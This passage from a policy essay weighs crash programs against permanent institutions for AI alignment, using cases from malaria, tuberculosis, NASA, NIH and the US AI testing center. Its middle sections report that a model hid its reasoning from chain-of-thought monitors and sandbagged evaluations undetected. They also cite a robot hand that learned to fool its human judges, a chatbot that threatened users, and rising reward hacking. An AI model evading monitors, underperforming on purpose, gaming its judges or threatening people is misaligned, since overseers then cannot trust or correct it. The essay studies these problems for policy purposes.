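| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 | 32 percent |

Lack of money was the most common reason for a weaker program. It contributed to 37 of the 68 cases according to the body of the paper, or 39 according to its abstract. In 17 cases somebody stopped the work on purpose, often because it had only ever been a pilot. India had about 100,000 malaria cases in 1965, just as an American commitment to supply DDT was ending. It could not make or buy enough to replace the American supply, and malaria cases reached 6 million in 1976. Thailand's donors phased out their aid in 1970 because malaria had fallen so far. Within six years the share of positive blood tests rose from 1.7 to 8 percent.

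The evidence about causes is thin. The reports suggested 273 causes but analyzed only 45 in depth. Of those 45, 27 involved weaker programs, so the better evidence still supports the main finding. A more serious limit is that Cohen and colleagues started from resurgences, so their 91 percent doesn't measure how often a weakened program leads to one. Their most useful figure on that question is that only four of the 50 programs they list as having eliminated malaria completely later had a resurgence. Some of the other 46, such as Taiwan's, had started with conditions very favorable to malaria and depended on foreign money. Individual countries can therefore finish eliminating malaria even if the worldwide campaign fails.

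Partial success is much more fragile, because spraying suppresses malaria without changing its basic reproduction number, R₀. This is the average number of new infections that one infection would cause if nobody was immune and nobody did anything to stop it. Suppose R₀ is 3 and spraying prevents 80 percent of transmission. Each infection then causes only 0.6 new ones, so 1,000 cases fall to about 6 after ten rounds of transmission. If the government then stops spraying, cases triple each round and pass 1,000 again after only five.

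A pilot project at Garki in northern Nigeria cut the share of people infected with malaria to below 5 percent, and the figure returned to around 50 percent after the project ended. But *Resurgent and delayed malaria* notes that resurgence is not inevitable if a country sustains a large reduction in transmission or an improvement in access to treatment. Cohen and colleagues conclude that countries should keep up control until no potential for transmission remains.

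### What New York paid for cutting tuberculosis services

Spending on tuberculosis fell as the disease declined in the United States, and the federal government ended its dedicated funding in 1972, according to *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011*. New York City had a fiscal crisis in 1975. Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues (2006) found in *The Impact of New York City's 1975 Fiscal Crisis* that the city's budget decisions contributed to the epidemic that followed.

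The number of tuberculosis patients in New York City nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, according to *Tuberculosis in New York City* (1995). *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London as it did in New York?* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) describes how the city lost control. In 1989, 40 percent of patients did not complete their treatment, which can let the bacteria become resistant. By the early 1990s, 19 percent of patients with a laboratory-confirmed infection had a strain that resisted several drugs. Officials recognized the need for action in 1987 but had no clear plan operating until 1992. By 1995 the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion. After heavy new spending, cases fell by 59 percent between 1992 and 1998.

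The cuts account for only part of the billion dollars. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* attributes the national resurgence to HIV, immigration, poor infection control and lower funding. Hayward and Coker add that drug-resistant strains spread mainly among HIV patients in hospitals. According to The Daily Beast's *How New York Beat Its TB Epidemic*, the tuberculosis specialist Lee Reichman agreed that HIV was the immediate cause but thought two decades of underfunding was the underlying one. Nobody knows what the epidemic would have cost if the city had kept its clinics open.

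Neither city seems to have remembered the lesson for long. Chicago considered closing its tuberculosis clinics in 2011, when cases reached a historic low. In New York, funding per case fell from $54,850 in 2007 to $23,980 about ten years later, according to Treatment Action Group (2018), which campaigns for such funding. Yet routine work can pay for itself even in a quiet period. Goldwater, Harris and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The return on investment of TB contact tracing in New York City* that tracing 3,250 people who had been near a patient prevented 64 cases. The city got its money back and saved another 95 cents for every dollar it spent.

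### Why success leads people to stop too soon

A successful program removes the visible harm that persuaded people to fund it. Cohen and colleagues call this the "out of sight, out of mind" paradox, and Reichman called it the "U-shaped curve of concern". Donors move their money to problems they can see, and staff become less careful. Official certification that malaria was gone seems to have made this worse in Mauritius, where the government stopped regular testing and cut back on mosquito control. Malaria returned after a natural disaster.

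Cuts also make it harder to see the problem come back. Suppose a city has 1,000 cases of a disease and its clinics detect 90 percent of them, so officials count 900. The city then closes some clinics. The next year there are 1,500 cases, but the remaining clinics detect only half, so officials count 750. The official count has fallen by 17 percent, although the number of cases has grown by half. New York had a similar but less extreme problem. The city did not routinely collect data on drug resistance or on whether patients finished their treatment, which delayed its response.

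People can also stop too soon because they think a program has failed. In the 1980s, American officials ended a malaria project in Zanzibar that they considered a failure, with about $1 million still unspent. On the island of Pemba, the infection rate rose from 23 percent in 1989 to more than 60 percent five years later. The project had apparently been doing more good than its sponsors realized. An alignment program with disappointing results could also be doing more good than it seems.

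None of this is inevitable. Many countries still vaccinate nearly all their children against diseases that parents no longer see, because health services treat vaccination as routine work. Cohen and colleagues want malaria control to be planned and budgeted the same way.

Whether upkeep is worth the money depends on how likely the problem is to be unfinished. The numbers in this illustration are invented. If the problem returns and nobody is working on it, the damage is $20 billion. A full program costs $100 million a year and would prevent 80 percent of that damage. A small team that only keeps watch costs $20 million a year and would prevent 60 percent. The expected cost of each choice over ten years is ten years of upkeep, plus the damage it fails to prevent multiplied by the chance that the problem is unfinished.

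| Chance that the problem is unfinished | Keep the full program | Keep a small team | Close everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | **$2.2 billion** | $2.6 billion | $6 billion |
| 10 percent | $1.4 billion | **$1 billion** | $2 billion |
| 1 percent | $1.04 billion | $0.28 billion | **$0.2 billion** |

With these numbers, the full program is the cheapest choice if the chance that alignment is unfinished is above 20 percent, closing everything is cheapest below about 1.7 percent, and keeping the small team is cheapest in between. But if the loss were $1 trillion, closing everything would make sense only if the chance were below about 1 in 3,000, and nobody can estimate it so precisely. With a large enough imagined loss, the calculation would therefore justify keeping any organization open forever, whether or not it was doing any good. The calculation helps funders choose between a large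 program and a small one, but they need direct evidence to decide whether the problem is over.

### AI safety verdicts go out of date

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of bad intentions. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at changing their reasoning on request. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but did not know whether that control would remain weak.

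It lasted only months. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI called for ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

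OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. Both findings could be true, since the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning might also receive fewer flags. Also monitoring the model's actions would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

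Alignment tests change too. The changelog to Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, shows that OpenAI (2026) had updated some of its alignment evaluations by September 22, less than three weeks after the release. OpenAI rightly added Astra's results on the new versions, but scores on the old and new versions may not be comparable.

Anthropic's label for alignment risk can stay the same while the risk rises, so someone who reads only the label can miss the increase. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for the more capable Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. As quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, it again rated the risk "very low", but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

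Ratings that measure different things are also easy to compare by mistake. In its May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) described the catastrophic risks from deploying the model as "low", but that rating covered chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research as well as misalignment. The change from "low" in May to "very low" in July therefore does not show that alignment improved. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, the model's separate alignment rating was also "very low". That critique praises the card's honesty and does not claim that the model is unsafe, but it argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify.

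Developers and outside testers can therefore give a useful assessment of one model at one time, but that doesn't show that the alignment problem is solved. An aircraft's certificate stays meaningful for decades because the design changes slowly. A government that closed an alignment program because this year's models had passed their tests would be relying on evidence about models that companies will soon replace.

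### Half-finished alignment can be worse than none

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, warn that alignment work itself can create a false sense of security, either because a system looks aligned when it isn't or because companies engage in safety washing. In an early experiment that shows the first problem, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge it on video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

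The third possibility, which matters most to an organization deciding whether to close, is that a method might make existing systems very safe but fail on more capable ones, and people might conclude that AI in general was safe when the danger was only temporarily low. Guest and colleagues use the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which alarmed the public in early 2023 by threatening some users. Microsoft could apparently have prevented much of this with existing training methods, but Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that it did not, because the incident did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. The argument is uncomfortable because no developer should release a badly behaved system for its educational value. Publishing failures found in testing is a better way to get the same benefit.

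Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that releasing a system would earn the developer $10 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $20 billion. Release is profitable on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 50 percent. If society as a whole would gain $50 billion from the release but lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, it benefits on average only if the chance is below 5 percent.

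If alignment research lowered the chance from 60 to 20 percent, the developer would release the system, and society would face an expected loss of $150 billion. If the researchers continued until the chance was 2 percent, society would gain $30 billion on average. Stopping partway could therefore do more harm than never starting, unless a regulator could block the release, so Guest and colleagues recommend licensing. They still consider alignment work extremely valuable and expect that institutions can manage these problems.

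### Organizations that outlive their purpose

An organization can also continue after its work is done. President Franklin Roosevelt, who was partly paralyzed by what his doctors diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Its March of Dimes campaigns collected small donations from millions of people. The foundation paid for Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and its 1954 trial, which involved about 1.8 million children. In April 1955 the researchers announced that the vaccine worked.

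The foundation now had thousands of local chapters and a famous name, but the problem it worked on had become much smaller. In 1958 it announced that it would take on birth defects. The next year it hired Virginia Apgar, the doctor who had devised the standard score for a newborn's health. It still exists as the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

This did little harm and probably a lot of good. The foundation announced the change openly, and donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. The United States still had several thousand polio cases a year in 1958, but the foundation had not abandoned the disease too early, because public health agencies continued to vaccinate people. The CDC had found new work in much the same way when malaria disappeared from the United States.

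An alignment institute that outlived its purpose could do harm. It would be one of the main sources of evidence on whether alignment was still a problem, and its staff would lose their jobs if the answer were no. They might exaggerate minor failures without meaning to, and governments might then restrict useful AI for no good reason. Skilled researchers would be working on a solved problem when they could be defending against misuse. The public might also stop believing the institute's warnings, including any that were correct.

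For now this risk is smaller than the risk of stopping early, since nobody has a general remedy even for reward hacking, but it is still worth planning for. A government could let the institute report the evidence but have people who work for neither the institute nor an AI company decide whether to close it. Employees of AI companies are biased toward closing it, because their employers would save money if the checks ended.

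### What evidence would justify closing an alignment program

The stopping rule for malaria suggests the first test. Monitoring a model and filtering its output are like spraying houses, because they suppress bad behavior but leave the tendency in place. A training method that removed the tendency would be more like reducing R₀. To tell the two apart, researchers could switch off the safeguards in a sealed environment, continue training the model on tasks that reward cheating, and see whether the cheating returns. If it does, the tendency is still there and the program's work isn't finished.

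The method should also work on several new generations of models, including other developers' models, without new research each time. One good generation is not enough, since METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in older models. Nobody knows how many would be enough, because some dangerous behavior may appear only in models above a certain level of ability. For smallpox, by contrast, WHO could choose two years without a case because an outbreak would normally have been detected well within that time.

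An audit that finds no faults is convincing only if the auditors would have found any that existed. Auditors could test their skill on models in which another team had planted faults. If they found all 60 of 60 planted faults, they could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about 5 percent of faults of that kind. This result might not apply to faults that develop naturally, which may be much harder to find than those people designed.

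A program devoted to reward hacking on coding tasks could realistically meet all these conditions. Its funders could then close it, keep a small team to test new models, and reserve the money and legal authority to reopen it. The evidence for systems much more capable than people cannot exist until somebody builds them, so nobody should promise an end date for that part of the work.

If Carlsmith's superintelligent helpers arrive, they may be the first to report that the research is complete. People would then need a way to check that report without trusting the helpers, so the team that does this checking should be the last part of the program to close.

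## Which form keeps its funding

A team that keeps checking whether AI systems are aligned needs money for years after most people have stopped worrying. The evidence that a permanent government institution would provide that money more reliably than a crash program is weaker than many people assume. One well-known study found that American agencies rarely close, but a later one found that most agencies founded after 1946 had closed by 1997. Permanent institutions can also lose much of their money or staff without closing.

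### How long agencies last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the organizations inside most of the main federal departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 from 1923, 148 (85 percent) still existed. The organizations ended at roughly half the rate at which American businesses failed.

David Lewis got a very different answer in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He used the government's official manuals to follow more than 400 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 62 percent had ended.

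Much of the difference comes from the methods. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed every organization that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. The wartime research office under Vannevar Bush, for example, is on neither of his lists. His 175 organizations had also already survived their early years, when an agency has few allies and little to show for its budget. Lewis followed agencies from their founding and included independent agencies, which Kaufman left out.

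By a rough calculation, Kaufman's organizations ended at about 0.3 percent a year, assuming a steady rate. The rate for Lewis's agencies was nearly 5 percent, if they started at even intervals and all had the same yearly chance of ending. At that rate, half of them would end within about 15 years. Lewis's figure is the better guide for a new alignment institute, because the institute would be young too. He also found that political turnover was one of the main causes of closure, so an agency is most at risk when its founders' opponents take power.

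Kaufman counted an organization as alive if it kept a continuous identity, even if its name and duties changed. This is reasonable for a study of survival, but an agency can count as alive in his data after it stops doing the work its founders wanted.

### What happens when attention moves on

The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1972 why support for a cause fades even if nobody solves the problem. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts first worry about something the public ignores. A dramatic event then alarms people, who feel confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Next they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and interest declines. Finally another issue takes its place, though attention may occasionally return.

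Downs thought this happened mostly to problems that do not hurt most people day to day, that come from arrangements that benefit many people or powerful ones, and that stop being exciting. Alignment meets the first two conditions, but AI incidents keep it exciting for now. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Downs would have expected that share to fall as people learned what they would have to give up under strict rules.

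He also noticed that organizations founded during the period of alarm usually keep working on the problem afterward. This is a good argument for founding a permanent body while people are worried, but we can't infer from it how much money the body will have later. The table shows NASA's total spending, including programs other than Apollo. The third column adjusts roughly for consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Spending | In 2026 prices | Share of federal spending |
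|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | $60 billion | 4.4 percent |
| 1969 (first Moon landing) | $4.3 billion | $38 billion | 2.3 percent |
| 1972 (last Moon landing) | $3.4 billion | $27 billion | 1.5 percent |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | $20 billion | 1.0 percent |

NASA's spending peaked three years before the first Moon landing. Part of the fall was natural, since NASA had finished building its launch sites and test stands, but the Vietnam War and new social programs were also competing for money. In 1970 NASA canceled three planned landings.

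Even so, Apollo had enough money to meet its goal. NASA then survived on about a third of its peak budget and has stayed near that level. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $24.9 billion for the agency. So a crash program can keep its funding while its goal is close and visible, and a permanent agency can survive after public enthusiasm fades. If an alignment program's budget fell the same way, it would be worse off than Apollo, because its hardest work might come last.

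### Permanent work on insecure money

The CVE catalog of software flaws shows that essential work can depend on a short contract. MITRE, a nonprofit, has run the catalog since 1999 with money from the US government, most recently from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the program's board that its contract would expire the next day. Security teams around the world depended on the catalog and had no agreed replacement. At the last moment, CISA extended the contract for 11 months.

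The scare led several board members to announce a nonprofit foundation, so that the catalog would no longer depend on a single government. The program was still running in July 2026, well after the extension was due to end. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027 and protections for its staffing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But a larger budget does not guarantee money for any particular contract.

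The CDC has a much stronger position on paper, with eighty years of history and its own line in the federal budget. But on April 1, 2025, the Trump administration began laying off about 2,400 people, nearly a fifth of the agency's employees. The childhood lead poisoning team lost its jobs while Milwaukee was asking for help with lead in its schools, and the CDC turned the city down because it no longer had the specialists. The agency later brought back several hundred people. In October, during a government shutdown, the administration sent layoff notices to about 1,300 more employees, then withdrew more than half within days.

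President Trump also proposed cutting the CDC's budget by about half for 2026. Congress refused, and early that year gave the agency about $9.2 billion, close to its previous level. Within days, the administration moved to cancel some $600 million in public health grants to four Democratic-led states, but a judge temporarily blocked the cancellations. Although Congress had protected the total budget, the executive branch still had a lot of control over who did the work and which partners received money.

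Supporters in many places can protect a program better than its legal status does. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small factories, has centers in every state. The administration requested no money for it for 2027, but the House bill kept it at $175 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. An alignment institute would have few such supporters, because most of its work would happen in one or two cities and the people it protected would not know it had helped them.

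### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that looked like a crash program. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, would lead it with Jan Leike, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to date. Most of the plan depended on that computing power, because the researchers intended to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing to let it do much of the remaining work.

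In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that six people familiar with the team all told Fortune it never received anything close to 20 percent. The team's computing came out of the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior executives routinely refused.

OpenAI had never said exactly what it was promising. According to one of the six, the team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last arrangement, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on schedule. The promise also referred to the computing OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If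 a company triples its computing every year, a fifth of what it has today will be less than 1 percent of what it has in three years.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of the sources said the computing problem then got worse. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

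Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Ten months into the four-year program, OpenAI told the remaining team of about 25 people that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work in the company.

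OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions, and the sources were anonymous, so nobody outside the company can check how much computing the team received. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they would emphasize testing models under development over theoretical ways to make future models safe. That research strategy is defensible, but it differs from the one the company had announced.

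The case shows that a sponsor can make a public promise and then leave the money under the control of managers who have other uses for it. A company whose products need the same chips as the research will always have other uses for them. An outside funder could avoid this by buying the computing itself, or by paying in stages as written terms are met. The case is weak evidence about whether a crash program can solve alignment, because the team had a goal and a deadline but not the exceptional resources that define such a program. It also doesn't show that governments would behave the same way, since Congress gave the Manhattan Project effectively unlimited money.

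A permanent safety team inside OpenAI might have done no better. In October 2024 the company also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had no four-year deadline.

### The American testing center

The US government's center for testing frontier AI has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, but the center survived. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role had hardly changed. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress has never established it by law, so an administration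 can rename it, reassign its work or close it.

The center has little money. The statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriations gave it "up to" $10 million, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, so the department could spend less. By contrast, Congress gave the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), far more than Trump had requested, including at least $55 million for AI research.

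The center's role changed more than its budget during 2026. In April the White House asked a new director, who had worked at Anthropic, to resign within days of his arrival. In June officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director left after a few months. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and in November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described a request that staff report informally to a White House office.

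The center still publishes some research, although AP also reported that it had stopped. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. NIST has also announced guidance, under the center's newest name, on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. But outsiders can no longer count on seeing assessment results for American models.

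Kaufman would probably have counted the center as a survivor, though a researcher who depended on its public reports might disagree. Some people told AP that moving closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. They may be right, but the center would then depend even more on one administration.

#### How much money, and from which bill?

In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to put the center into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that too little and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans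 hoped to pass an AI bill before the new Congress met on January 3. That bill would authorize $100 million a year, but only for 2027 to 2029.

Both bills would authorize spending, meaning Congress permits it, but the center would receive the money only if Congress also appropriated it, usually one year at a time. A law could therefore give the center a secure legal existence and duties while leaving its budget at $10 million.

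The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the center to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, or about $460,000 per person including computing and other costs. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million, so the idea has support on both sides. IFP considers the center's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the center to have direct access to a senior official and to place its own staff inside AI companies. The center would also sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidize computing for their alignment teams. Such a contract might have helped the Superalignment team, because someone outside OpenAI could have enforced the terms attached to the money.

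Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested after the November elections that Congress fund the center through must-pass legislation, such as government funding bills or the annual defense bill. A president can veto a separate AI bill with few consequences, but vetoing a must-pass bill could shut down the government or leave the military without a budget.

The seat counts explain why he prefers this route. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. They would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto, including at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

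Must-pass bills have their own problems. Government funding was due to run out on December 11, and Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the talks in late November as deadlocked. Some Democrats wanted a stopgap into early 2027, when they would have more leverage. A stopgap normally continues the previous year's amounts, so the center would stay at about $10 million unless Congress wrote in an exception. Even if a must-pass bill gave the center more money, its supporters might have to secure the increase again the following year.

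Congress could also assign the work elsewhere. A House bill introduced in November would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, and other bills would create a new body in the Commerce Department. More government money for AI testing might therefore not reach the staff who have been testing models since 2024.

### $5 billion for AI in science

The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and much more money is available for this kind of work. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the administration will spend the money on research awards, specialized datasets and facilities. The pledge is 500 times the testing center's annual budget, though it covers many agencies and may be spread over several years.

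Much of this is existing money. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. Overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, and lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up. A crash program for alignment could be funded in the same way, and its supporters should ask which permanent programs would pay for it. If the money came from basic research in mathematics or computer science, the program might weaken fields it relied on.

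### Ways to protect the money

Governments and donors have several ways to protect a program from shifts in mood, but each also makes the program harder to change when there is good reason to.

| Device | Main protection | Main cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | An administration can't close the body alone | Duties are hard to update as AI changes |
| Multi-year appropriation | No annual fight over the budget | Money stays committed to an old plan |
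| Industry fees | Income continues when public interest fades | The body depends on the companies it checks |
| Endowment | Income with no further votes | Ties up a large sum, and nobody can easily close the body |
| Prepaid grants | Teams can finish their projects | The funder can't stop a failing project |

A statute is the obvious way to protect the testing center. In later work, Lewis found that agencies designed to be independent of the president tend to last longer. Britain's ARIA has similar protection. But a law can expire, as the main American law on sharing information about cyberattacks did for about six weeks in late 2025. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a later extension, only until December 11, 2026. A statute could also define frontier AI by a measure that goes out of date within two years, and a divided Congress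 might take much longer to correct it.

Multi-year appropriations suit research with an uncertain schedule. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments for biological and other attacks, so that companies would know they had a buyer if their products worked. Congress later moved some of the money to other programs, so the promise was not absolute. An alignment fund could also promise to buy a method that passed agreed tests, but its managers would need permission to change the tests.

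Fees have worked well for drug regulation. Since 1992, companies have paid the FDA when they apply to sell a new drug, and the fees now cover most of the cost of review. Congress must renew the system every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge. If five developers shared IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. But if one left the market or refused to pay, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income. Charging by the amount of computing a company uses would spread the cost as the industry grew.

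Dedicated income doesn't guarantee enough investment either. The FAA gets most of its money from taxes on tickets and fuel. After a technical failure stopped flights nationwide in November 2026, the transportation secretary still had to ask Congress for $50.1 billion in emergency funds to overhaul air traffic control, according to Steptoe.

An endowment costs the most up front. If a fund can safely spend 4 percent of its value each year, it needs 25 times its annual budget. An institute that spent $84 million a year would need $2.1 billion. Funding the institute for only ten years, at the same rate of return, would take about $680 million. A government might reasonably prefer to spend the $2.1 billion on research now if dangerous systems could arrive within three years.

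Prepaid grants cost less because they protect particular projects. The teams that UK AISI has already funded do not need a second round to finish their current work. But paying in advance uses up the budget quickly. A funder with $30 million a year can start 60 projects that each cost $500,000 a year if it pays for one year at a time, but only 20 if it pays for three years in advance. A funder that prepays also gives up the staged payments in the $100 million grants proposal, which let a funder stop when the results are poor.

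No funding arrangement can protect an institution from a government determined to get around it. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back $7.4 billion that the Biden administration had committed to Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a national center for semiconductor research. Congress had funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that it would not need an annual appropriation. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to request the next quarter's money, and that July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

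Crash programs have the advantage of needing only one funding vote. If a program runs for three years at $1 billion a year, Congress can approve the full $3 billion while the public is still alarmed. A permanent institute has to win a vote every year, including the years when nothing has gone wrong. The crash program loses this advantage if it misses its deadline, because its managers must then explain the failure and ask for more money.

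## Which form keeps its people

Supporters of a crash program argue that it can attract established experts who would never take a job at a government agency. A leading researcher might leave a university or company for three years to work on an urgent problem, then go back. Supporters of a standing institution argue that it trains people who would otherwise never have entered the field, because it can hire beginners and wait for them to become skilled.

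Both claims could be true, since they concern different people. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists returned to their universities after the war, which suggests they wanted to help in an emergency rather than spend a career designing weapons. But some leading alignment researchers have joined government agencies. Paul Christiano worked at the American testing center, and UK AISI hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind.

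### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A large crash program would have to persuade scientists in other fields to work on alignment. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has estimated the cost of such a switch in medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often lets scientists propose their own topics but also sets aside money for narrow ones, such as pediatric brain tumors. Myers studied competitions for this set-aside money, worth roughly $2 million to $3 million each. He measured how closely each topic resembled scientists' earlier publications, then looked at who applied.

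Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but how close a scientist was to the topic mattered much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in research funds in return for changing direction by 30 percent, which is more than any of NIH's common grants provides.

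Myers also compared the winners with scientists whose proposals were equally good but had worse chances because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their work was closer to what NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years. Effects of that length would be enough for a three-year crash program, but a funder who wanted people to stay in alignment would probably have to keep paying them.

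*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that more productive scientists tend to pursue targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the cost of getting them to switch topics.

UK AISI's alignment grants average roughly £450,000 (about $600,000), so on these figures they would mostly attract people whose work was already close to alignment. The comparison is loose because a biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and years of retraining, while a machine-learning researcher can study deception with much of the same code and computers. The people who could switch most easily probably already work at AI companies, where salaries are highest.

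### After the NIH budget doubled

NIH's annual budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Growth then slowed sharply and stopped by 2006. After inflation, the 2007 budget was 6.6 percent smaller than 2004's. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined how this affected researchers' careers.

During the surge, laboratories quickly hired more postdocs (researchers with doctorates who work temporarily under a senior scientist), many of them from abroad. But the number of scientists running their own laboratories barely changed. When the budget stopped growing, more people were competing for the grants they needed to become independent.

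| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to first-time applicants | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 22.7 percent | 20.5 percent | 14.7 percent |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0 percent | 35.1 percent | 23.6 percent |

NIH therefore gave fewer of these grants to newcomers in 2006 than before the doubling began. One reason is that the average new award rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006. Scientists responded to the worse odds by submitting more proposals, which left them less time for research and for reviewing each other's applications.

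Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that the doubling increased scientific output, though nobody knows what would have happened without it. They do not blame it for all of young scientists' difficulties. The share of these grants going to people aged 35 or younger fell from 22 percent in 1980 to 3 percent in 2005, mostly because of a longer trend toward older grant holders.

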